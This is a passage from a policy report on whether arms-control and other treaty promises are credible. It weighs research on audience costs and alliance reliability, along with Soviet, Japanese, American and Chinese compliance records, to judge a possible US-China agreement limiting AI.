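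A borrower who puts up a house as collateral makes a credible commitment, meaning that others can believe the promise because breaking it would leave the borrower worse off than keeping it. In arms control, the penalty for breaking a promise depends on getting caught. Suppose a government would gain 10 by secretly breaking a limit and lose 50 if others found out. On average, it would benefit from cheating only if the chance of discovery were below 20%.

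Some of the loss from breaking an arms-control promise comes from abroad, when other signatories stop complying or cut off trade. The rest comes from home, where a leader who publicly goes back on his word loses standing with voters, colleagues or generals. Political scientists call this domestic loss "audience costs".

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, presents a mathematical model of military crises. Two leaders confront each other in public, and at every moment each chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. Backing down does a leader more political harm at home the longer the confrontation has gone on. A bluffer would therefore back down early, so a leader who stays in probably means what he says. Fearon thought democratic leaders could send this signal more convincingly because voters can remove them. The paper does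 not count real cases, and its model covers threats rather than treaties.

Sceptics argue that an arms-control treaty should constrain the Chinese Communist Party less than it would a democratic government, because the Party is less likely to be caught cheating and would suffer less at home if it were. In a democracy, a reporter, an opposition politician, a judge or an unhappy official can expose a secret weapons programme, and voters can then punish the government. The Party allows no opposition, controls the courts and the press, and can keep foreign accusations off Chinese screens.

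Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco found in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* that a free press and the rules for appointing and removing leaders were among the important influences on audience costs. In one American case of press exposure, The New York Times revealed in September 2001 that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Some arms-control lawyers thought the ban on biological weapons did not allow this, but American officials called the work defensive. It had gone on for several years before the newspaper found out. People inside the government talked to reporters, and the reporters were not imprisoned, which reporters in China could not count on.

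### Which dictators have an audience

Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that an autocrat's audience may be the few dozen people who could overthrow him. In her account, audience costs arise only if these insiders are able and willing to act together against the leader, they think worse of him for making a threat and backing down than for never making it, and foreigners can see that he is vulnerable.

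The Soviet Union after Stalin met these conditions. The men who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the support of the secret police, which he did not personally control, and nearly all of them kept their jobs afterwards. Saddam Hussein's colleagues could not do the same because he ran the security services himself and filled the top posts with relatives and loyalists.

Weeks tested the argument on more than 1,500 military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She measured how often the target of a threat or attack responded with military action, on the assumption that targets resist less when they believe the threat. After allowing for relative power, distance and the issue in dispute, she estimated the chance of resistance at about 27% when the challenger was a democracy, about the same for single-party regimes, 37% for military regimes and 48% for personalist regimes, in which one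 leader controls appointments and the security services.

China was fairly clearly a single-party regime under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. It has since become more personalist, as Xi had the presidential term limit removed in 2018 and has purged senior generals. Perhaps the rest of the Politburo could still remove him, but foreigners cannot tell, and Weeks argues that the threat of removal makes a leader more credible only if foreigners can see it.

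Her finding also applies less well to arms control than it first seems to. A leader who bluffs and backs down embarrasses his colleagues in public, but one who secretly keeps a forbidden weapons programme may have their full support, and some of them probably run it. Weeks showed that many autocrats have an audience at home, but she did not show that this audience would object to cheating.

Other scholars doubt that audience costs matter much anywhere. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for them in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided threats they could not back out of, and the public cared more about the policy than about whether leaders did what they had said. Authoritarian governments threatened by democracies did not reason about audience costs as the theory expects. If that is right, American negotiators cannot expect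 Beijing to believe a president's promise more because he faces voters.

### Whether democracies make better allies

Research on alliances is closer to the question, because an alliance is a written promise that may later be hard to keep. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Brett Ashley Leeds, 2003) found that allies kept their promises about 75% of the time in wars from 1816 to 1944. Non-democracies broke their promises more often, which supports the sceptics, but so did great powers and states whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed.

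Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, found that democracies were less likely than other states to intervene when an ally went to war. Earlier researchers had looked at how long alliances last and noticed that democratic ones last longer. Gartzke and Gleditsch suggested that democracies are less reliable partly because few voters have time to follow foreign policy, which lets organised interest groups turn it to their own ends. They also pointed to elections, which replace the government that made the promise with one that may have campaigned against it.

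A third answer is that regime type makes little difference. Democracy and peace share some causes, so a simple comparison can credit democracy with the effects of those causes. When *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, by Gibler and Nieman, also modelled how states develop, it found that democracies were no more reliable as allies than other regimes. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* (Nieman and Gibler, 2023) summarises a later article of theirs, which found that reliability depended on the strategic situation and whether an ally had a chance to go back on its promise. They point to Poland, which raised its military budget by 60% after Russia invaded Ukraine, even though it belongs to an alliance of democracies and had Biden's pledge to defend "every inch" of its territory.

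Competent researchers have found democracies more reliable, less reliable and about as reliable, depending on the test, so the effect of regime type is probably small or depends heavily on circumstances. A negotiator should not assume from these findings that China would cheat because it is authoritarian, or that the United States would comply because it is a democracy. However, none of these studies tests the sceptics' strongest point. Everyone can see when a country fails to defend its ally, but the sceptics worry about promises that a government can break without anyone noticing, where the absence of a free press should matter most.

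### Whether signing changes anything

Most governments keep most of the treaties they sign. This doesn't show that the treaties changed their behavior, because governments may often sign treaties that only require what they would have done anyway.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) examined this problem in an agreement unrelated to arms control. By accepting Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, a member country promises not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions, such as imports. The data cover up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted these payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that had not, so the promise appears to work very well.

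But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. IMF officials encouraged this by generally pressing a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Some of the reasons for signing, such as a government's real commitment to open markets, cannot be measured directly, so von Stein used a statistical model to estimate their combined influence. She estimated that they accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect attributed to the treaty under ordinary methods. In the first year after lifting their restrictions, signatories were still 13% less likely than other countries to bring them back. From the second year, the treaty had almost no effect of its own, whereas Beth Simmons had earlier estimated an effect of 23%.

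Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accepted that selection was a problem but argued that a treaty can constrain governments even if those that join are already willing to comply. They objected that von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions, and found that selection explained much less of the gap between the two estimates than she thought.

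Even the part they agree on affects how to interpret a Chinese signature. If the Party accepted a demanding limit on AI, its signature would mainly show that its leaders had already decided they could live with the limit. The best evidence of that decision would be what Chinese regulators and companies had done in the years before. A signature shows this only if joining is burdensome, as it was for Article VIII but not for the September 2026 texts. Von Stein's results suggest that if the leaders' reasons for signing disappeared, the signature alone would not keep them compliant for long.

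### Soviet germs and Soviet missiles

The Soviet Union is the most useful case for comparison, because the same ruling party flagrantly broke one arms-control treaty and carried out another.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and then expanded its existing germ weapons programme. The convention has no inspectors, and a government that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. From 1974 Soviet leaders hid much of the programme inside Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, who had run a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, later said that in wartime the plant could have produced 300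 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but secretly kept a biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government said in 1980 that it suspected a treaty violation, but it couldn't prove one, and some respected Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible. Firm evidence of the wider programme came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

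The Soviet case strongly supports the sceptics, since no newspaper investigated Sverdlovsk and no deputy asked questions about it. But the lack of inspection also helped to create the motive for cheating. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly doing the same work, although Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Nixon's government had no inspectors' reports to prove this to them.

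The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Each side checked the other's declared sites at the start and watched the other blow up, crush or burn its missiles. Each could then make 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years: 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Up to 30 American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory had made the banned SS-20 and was still making a permitted missile, the SS-25, with a similar first stage. A satellite could not tell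 which missile was inside a closed canister, so the inspectors measured what left the factory and X-rayed some of it.

The Soviet Union kept one promise and broke the other under the same regime and the same leader, so neither can explain the contrast. Gorbachev was a reformer, but the biological weapons programme continued under him in the same years that his officers were destroying missiles in front of Americans.

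Ease of detection is the obvious explanation, and a third Soviet case supports it. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking satellites. In 1989 they admitted it broke the treaty, and later took it down. The radar was larger than a football pitch and so was hard to hide, unlike a fermenter for anthrax, which looks much like one for vaccines.

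The two treaties also differed in what Moscow gained by complying. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending, and the INF Treaty removed American Pershing II missiles that could hit Soviet targets within minutes of launch. He might have got rid of many SS-20s even with fewer inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention offered Moscow much less, because the Americans had already given up their biological weapons. Inspection therefore explains only part of why the Soviet Union complied with the INF Treaty, though it probably explains why Washington could believe Moscow was complying.

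Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the American government publicly accused Russia, by then under Vladimir Putin, of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. This fits both the theory that governments cheat when inspectors leave and the theory that personalist dictators cheat more. Russia's incentives had also changed, since several of its neighbours, including China, were free to build such missiles. Because all three conditions had changed, the case can't show which change mattered.

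South Africa's history is a reason not to give too much weight to elections and newspapers. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which opposes any binding AI agreement, lists it with Iraq among the countries that turned out to have had secret germ-weapons programmes. Under apartheid, South Africa had competitive elections for its white minority and an often critical press, but neither exposed the programme while it was running.

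### Japan leaves the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the main naval powers' battleship fleets by total weight: 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. There were no inspectors, but a battleship took about four years to build, in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could often watch or ask about. Japan understated the weight of some cruisers but broadly kept to the battleship limits.

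The domestic audience that mattered most in Japan wanted to end the naval limits. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi forced the London treaty through over the objections of naval leaders, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot him; he died the following year. The most dangerous part of his domestic audience thus punished him for making a promise, although theories of audience costs usually assume that audiences punish leaders for breaking them. A Chinese general who thought that Xi had traded away the army's best weapon might feel similar resentment, though he would have fewer ways to act on it.

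Party politicians lost power to the military over the next few years, and after the army seized Manchuria in 1931 the navy wanted a fleet that could face the American one. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. The limits expired at the end of 1936, and in 1937 Japan began to build the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 65,000 tons, where the old limit for a single ship had been 35,000.

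The R Street Institute argues that the naval treaties favoured the country willing to leave, because the others had spent years planning their fleets around limits that Japan no longer recognised. This is partly true, but the Depression and an unwilling Congress had held the American navy back more than the treaty had. The United States had not built up to its treaty limits, and Congress authorised it to do so only in March 1934. Japan's notice of withdrawal also gave its rivals time to respond, and the United States began building new battleships in 1937.

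Japan wanted to leave the treaty because both its regime and its incentives had changed. It had to announce its departure because it almost certainly could not have hidden an entire extra battle fleet.

### American withdrawals

The United States has left several agreements this century, usually in the open and with notice.

| Agreement | Announcement or notice | Departure | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
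| ABM Treaty (1972) | December 2001 | June 2002 | To build defences against missiles from smaller states |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | May 2018 | Immediate, with sanctions restored by November | The deal was too weak and parts of it would expire |
| INF Treaty (1987) | February 2019 | August 2019 | Russian violation |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | November 2019 | November 2020; rejoined February 2021 | Unfair economic burden |
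| Paris Agreement, second time | January 2025 | January 2026 | Unfair economic burden |

The United States followed the exit clauses in three of these agreements, but the Iran deal had none. It was a political understanding endorsed by the UN Security Council, and other governments argued that the United States had violated the Council's resolution by restoring sanctions. This case damaged America's reputation the most, because international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran had also already shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, which it could not easily get back when Trump changed American policy.

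China saw this firsthand, since it had helped negotiate the deal and was a participant in it. The end of the ABM Treaty also hurt China, although it had never signed the treaty. China then had only about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States, so even a modest American defence looked threatening. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, has written that many Chinese experts see American missile defence as a search for absolute security at other countries' expense. On that view, Washington will accept limits only until it sees a way to become invulnerable, and a Chinese analyst could easily apply the same reasoning to superintelligence.

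Chinese officials also use the withdrawals as a debating point. In *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), the foreign ministry listed the American departures from the INF Treaty, the Paris Agreement and the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. It also accused Washington of obstructing checks on biological weapons. That charge has substance, because in 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and site visits to the 1972 ban on those weapons. American officials said the protocol would fail to catch cheats while exposing American commercial and defence secrets.

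The ministry's list presents the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty as a bid for freedom to build new weapons, and it omits the Russian missile that came first. Beijing has not always objected to American withdrawals. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter gave Taiwan a year's notice that he was ending its defence treaty with the United States. Beijing had demanded an end to the treaty as a condition of diplomatic relations. Senators sued to stop Carter, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case.

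American law may not be enough to make an AI agreement last. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, but George W. Bush left it without asking the Senate again. Senator Edward Markey told an audience in 2023 that nothing Xi and Biden said to each other would bind "the next two presidents", according to The Washington Times. He wanted Congress to pass laws instead, which are harder to undo than a conversation. The two AI understandings that American officials announced after the Shenzhen meeting have no published text, and Congress has not voted on them, so the next president could drop them without even giving notice.

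Gartzke and Gleditsch described this weakness in democracies, where elections bring in leaders who never made the promise. The Paris Agreement is the clearest example, since the United States has now joined twice and left twice, with each reversal following a change of president. The Party does not alternate in power with rivals, which gives Beijing one advantage as a partner for as long as its leaders still want the agreement.

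### Open exit and secret cheating

Lawful withdrawal and secret violation both end a government's restraint, but withdrawal lets other governments know that the limit is gone, so they can respond. If a government cheats in secret, the others go on restraining themselves while it pulls ahead. Of the major cases here, the Soviet germ programme was worse than any of the American withdrawals, because for almost two decades other governments could not be sure there was a violation to respond to.

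A country that only ever leaves treaties openly may still be an unsafe partner, because the protection notice gives depends on what the other countries can do with the time. Two years' notice was useful in the 1930s, when a battleship took about four years to build. Under a limit on training runs, six months' notice would let both governments prepare data and chips for a larger run and start it on the day the limit ended. The notice would prevent surprise but do little to protect the country with fewer chips, currently China.

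American officials worry mostly that China would train a forbidden model in secret and that no Chinese journalist would report it. Chinese officials have more reason to worry that the United States would accept their concessions and then leave the agreement under a new president, as it did with the Iran nuclear deal. More inspectors would help with the first worry but not the second, since inspectors had reported that Iran was complying when the United States left.

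## China's record under earlier agreements

Beijing's record is uneven, like that of Moscow, which kept one arms-control treaty while breaking another. Critics of a deal with China usually cite Hong Kong, the South China Sea and commercial hacking, while supporters cite chemical weapons inspections and the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A fair assessment has to include cases from both lists and some that neither side mentions much. It also has to cover both promises that outsiders can monitor and promises they can't, deals with Washington alone and treaties with almost every country, and a few agreements that touch on what Beijing regards as its own territory. This section judges each case by whether Beijing gave something up, kept its word and let others check.

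### Nuclear and missile exports

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets China and four other countries keep nuclear weapons, provided they negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and don't help anyone else build them. China joined in 1992, keeping its weapons but giving up some export business. In the 1980s and 1990s it helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, worked with Iran on nuclear technology and sold missiles to both and to Saudi Arabia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026). A 1983 American intelligence estimate attributed the early nuclear exports mainly to a need for hard currency.

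Some of this trade continued after China joined. In 1995 a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. American intelligence found out, members of Congress demanded sanctions, and in May 1996 Beijing promised not to help nuclear facilities outside international safeguards. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and records of nuclear material to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Beijing tightened its export rules the following year. American officials now accept that the Chinese state is no longer directly involved in nuclear or missile transfers.

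In February 1992 Beijing assured Washington in writing that it would follow the guidelines on missile exports of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier countries that China has never joined. In September President George H. W. Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 fighter aircraft. American intelligence concluded that by the end of the year China was shipping M-11 missiles to Pakistan. Beijing denied breaking its promise. Washington imposed sanctions in 1993, lifted them in return for a clearer promise in 1994, and obtained a broader one in 2000. In April 2001, according to the Carnegie Endowment, Beijing openly linked the issue to Taiwan, warning that planned American arms sales to the island could damage cooperation on non-proliferation.

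The remaining trade is mostly in missile parts and ingredients, sold by companies and individual brokers. In April 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned five companies in China over missile propellant ingredients for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A year later the State Department described entities in China as Iran's main source for a range of missile equipment. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that China had not tried hard enough to stop such sales, and that after 20 years "over time it becomes a choice". He has a point, since a government that could halt Ant Group's share sale could probably close down a missile-parts broker if it cared as much.

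Checks on China's nuclear industry are voluntary, because the NPT requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. China has accepted safeguards on its civil reactors. But it stopped reporting its stock of civil plutonium to the IAEA after submitting its figures for 2016, having reported every year until then. It has also built five power reactors in Pakistan. The United States says that supplying three of them broke the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China joined in 2004. China says an older agreement with Pakistan covers all five.

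### The nuclear limits Beijing refused

China has never accepted a ceiling on its own nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, compared with a Pentagon estimate in the low 200s in 2020. The Bulletin calls China the only one of the five nuclear powers in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) whose arsenal is growing significantly, though the other four are adding warheads too. The NPT sets no maximum, so China's buildup is not a clear violation, but it is hard to reconcile with the treaty's duty to negotiate towards disarmament.

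The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that since 2020 Beijing has resisted three-way talks with Washington and Moscow and has insisted that they cut their arsenals first. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, calls the demand for such talks "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible" in the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The objection has some force, since the United States and Russia each have six or seven times as many warheads as China, and a freeze at present numbers would keep China far behind both. Washington has not been eager for limits either. When its last nuclear treaty with Russia expired in February 2026, Trump did not take up Putin's offer to keep to the old limits for another year.

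China agreed to talks with the United States about nuclear risks, and officials met in November 2023. In July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it was suspending the next round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. This was not a breach, since no agreement obliged China to keep talking, but it suggests that Beijing will suspend arms-control talks to protest about another issue, even when the talks require very little of it.

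### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that Beijing can accept foreign inspectors. China and the United States both ratified it on 25 April 1997. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit ordinary factories as well as military sites, because a plant that makes ink or pesticide may be able to make ingredients for mustard gas or nerve agents. Companies declare what they produce. The OPCW picks a plant, usually gives a few days' notice, and sends a team to tour the site and compare the equipment and records with the declaration. The operator can protect trade secrets as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' questions.

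The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) reports 701 OPCW inspections in China by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) reports 710 by March 2025. These are Beijing's figures, but the OPCW keeps its own count and would notice if they were inflated. In a statement to the OPCW, China (2025) said that it pays over 20% of the organisation's budget.

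The system has stopped working at least once. The OPCW's director-general said that the organisation would not complete its industrial inspections for 2022 because of travel restrictions in China, as China (2022) acknowledged. Beijing was keeping nearly everyone out at the time, so this is weak evidence of bad faith, but it shows that a government can suspend access for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

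American officials also have doubts about what the inspectors don't see. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) declined to certify China's compliance because of military research on toxins and on drugs such as fentanyl, which can incapacitate or kill people when sprayed. It certified Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria as violators, a more serious finding. Beijing replied that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement, though it had opposed a 2021 OPCW decision against spraying such drugs. The doubts predate the fentanyl research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Chemical Overview* quotes a 2010 State Department report that could not confirm whether China had fully declared its past chemical weapons work.

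A government with suspicions like these can demand a challenge inspection, in which a team goes at very short notice to any site the government names. No member has ever asked for one, so China has never undergone the strictest check it has accepted.

American suspicions have sometimes been wrong. In 1993 American officials said that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until a search in a Saudi port, with American advisers present, found no such ingredients. Washington did not apologise, and Chinese officials still bring up the incident. They would bring this grievance to any agreement that relied on American intelligence alone.

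The ban on biological weapons, which China joined in 1984, covers similar research and has no inspectors. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) dates a Chinese germ-weapons programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, which would mean it continued for some years after China joined. China has filed a declaration every year since 1989 but has never mentioned such a programme. The department calls both this and current military research on toxins a "concern", its term for when it has reason for suspicion but has not reached a finding. It has raised the matter for more than thirty years and still can't determine whether China is complying.

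### The alleged nuclear test of June 2020

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, after 45 nuclear tests. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and it cannot take effect until they and seven other countries do. Both governments have said they will not test in the meantime.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told a conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. DiNanno said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock wave. Liang cites an American scientific study finding that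 decoupling in hard rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so one of 300 tons would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. The treaty's monitoring network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes and above.

The CTBTO (2026), which runs the network, said the same day that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reports that the Chinese ambassador in Vienna cited this statement when he rejected the accusation. Eleven days later, the CTBTO (2026) added that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans had named. The events were far below 500 tonnes, and the organisation could not tell from this data alone what had caused them.

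Other specialists could not settle the charge either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal whose pattern could fit an explosion, but said that natural earthquakes can produce similar ones and that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in pictures of the old test site. The Arms Control Association noted that both events were more than 100 kilometres from that site.

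The timing of the accusation is one reason to doubt it. Three months earlier, Trump had announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and a Chinese spokesman called the charge a pretext for doing so. The U.S. State Department had also reported no new testing issue in April 2025, although it was still worried about Chinese secrecy. But PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* cites a 2020 American report that said China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised that year's report for offering little evidence.

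The charge against China is unproven on the public evidence. The treaty provides for on-site inspections that might settle such a dispute, but only once it is in force, and the United States and China are both holding that up. Washington is trying to improve its own detection. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* describes an underground blast in Nevada in September 2026, which used conventional explosives to study how a muffled test looks from a distance.

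### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

For years, Chinese state hackers stole designs, prices and negotiating plans from foreign companies. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with such thefts. In August 2015 The Washington Post reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from them. Beijing quickly sent Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member in charge of domestic security, to Washington. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage.

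The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, so a Chinese agency could still steal a fighter jet's design for the air force without breaking the promise. There were no inspectors and no agreed definition of a violation. The only penalty was the sanctions that Obama had held back.

The best-known figures come from *Red Line Drawn* (June 2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It examined 72 groups suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. Over two years the monthly number fell by about 90%. But CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the next day.

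In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later American prosecutors charged two men with stealing from dozens of companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and Britain and other allies joined in accusing China of breaking its commitments. China denied the accusations.

There are several explanations for the fall and the later return:

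- The threat of sanctions worked for as long as relations were good enough to protect. By 2018 the two countries were in a tariff war, and Beijing had less to lose. But FireEye's figures began to drop in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge.
- Xi was reorganising the army at the time and punishing officers who hacked for private profit. This fits the early start of the decline, and would mean that the promise cost him little.
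- The work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilful. Security companies then counted fewer break-ins partly because they noticed fewer.
- Chinese hackers turned to targets with military value, which the pledge did not cover.

All four are probably partly true. The threat of sanctions seems to have mattered, because Beijing had until then refused even to accept a distinction between commercial and other espionage, and it gave way within weeks of the news report. Nobody knows how much theft the promise itself prevented, because nobody could count the break-ins that went unnoticed.

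### CFC-11

Measurement was much better under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which drew less attention from politicians. The treaty phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used to expand insulating foam. From 1999 an international fund gave China $150 million to help close its CFC factories. Beijing reported that it had ended production in 2007, ahead of the 2010 deadline.

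Atmospheric CFC-11 fell as expected until about 2012, then fell more slowly. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the American weather agency NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the world was emitting about 13,000 tonnes a year more than it had on average from 2002 to 2012. They suspected new production in eastern Asia. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted to its investigators that they used the gas, which was cheaper than the legal substitute.

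Matthew Rigby and colleagues located much of the source a year later, and they did not need Beijing's permission to do it. Stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma measure the air continuously. Readings jumped when the wind came from eastern China, and the team used weather models to trace the air back to where it had picked up the gas. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase.

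Chinese officials said their own inspectors had found only small amounts, far too little to account for the measurements. But they also raided factories, prosecuted offenders and promised more monitoring stations. Measurements on the same islands showed that emissions fell as a result. In a 2021 paper by Sunyoung Park and colleagues, emissions from eastern China were about 7,200 tonnes a year in 2008–2012, about 15,000 in 2014–2017 and 5,000 in 2019. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000.

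No evidence has emerged that China's leaders ordered the production or knew about it, and the companies were breaking Chinese law. Beijing corrected this failure of enforcement within about a year and a half of the first paper, in the middle of the tariff war, when it had no reason to do Washington a favour. A sceptic can fairly reply that Beijing acted only after foreigners had embarrassed it, never explained who had made all the missing gas, and gave up little by closing some foam-makers. An AI company that the government sees as a national champion would be much harder to shut down.

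### Trade promises

When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, it accepted that other members could bring complaints against it before panels of trade judges. In a 2018 study for the Cato Institute, James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu found that China had moved at least some way towards opening its market to foreign competitors in 21 of 22 completed cases. The complaining government had not pursued the remaining case.

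But China's compliance was often late or narrow. In 2012, a WTO panel ruled that China was unlawfully protecting its own card payment company. American Express didn't begin processing payments inside China until 2020, when two Chinese phone apps already dominated the market. The US government also complains about subsidies and the state's hidden influence over companies, which WTO rules cover poorly. The United States has itself blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeal court, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

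China did far worse on the Phase One deal, which it signed with Trump in January 2020. It promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that it bought about 58% of the promised total, and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic and the grounding of a Boeing airliner explain some of the shortfall, and many economists had thought the targets impossible from the start. Beijing did carry out other parts of the deal, such as opening financial services to foreign companies. Anyone could track the purchases in monthly customs figures, but that didn't help much because the deal's only penalty was more tariffs, and Washington already had tariffs on most Chinese goods.

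### Hong Kong and the South China Sea

In the Joint Declaration of 1984, a treaty with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong would keep a high degree of autonomy, its own courts and its existing freedoms for fifty years after Britain handed it over in 1997. China broadly kept this promise at first, despite growing interference. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document with no practical significance. After the huge protests of 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020, and the police arrested most of the leading opposition politicians. In March 2021 Beijing cut the number of directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90. Britain declared that China was in continuing breach of the treaty.

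Beijing replies that the declaration gave Britain no say over Hong Kong after 1997 and that the law ended violent unrest. This is a weak answer because the treaty's promises run until 2047. Beijing did preserve Hong Kong's currency, customs territory and commercial courts, which are useful to it, but it destroyed organised opposition on Chinese soil.

China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. The convention lets one member take some disputes with another to arbitration, and in 2013 the Philippines did so against China over the South China Sea. China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about sovereignty and sea borders, which the tribunal had no power to judge. The tribunal mostly rejected this objection. In July 2016 it ruled that China had no legal basis for the historic rights it claimed over most of the sea's resources, and that China had built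 an artificial island at Mischief Reef, in the Philippines' economic zone. The ruling is final under the convention, but China declared it null and void and still has a military base on the reef.

Other great powers have behaved similarly. The United States refused to accept a World Court ruling in favour of Nicaragua in 1986, and it has never joined the Law of the Sea convention.

### Hotlines in a crisis

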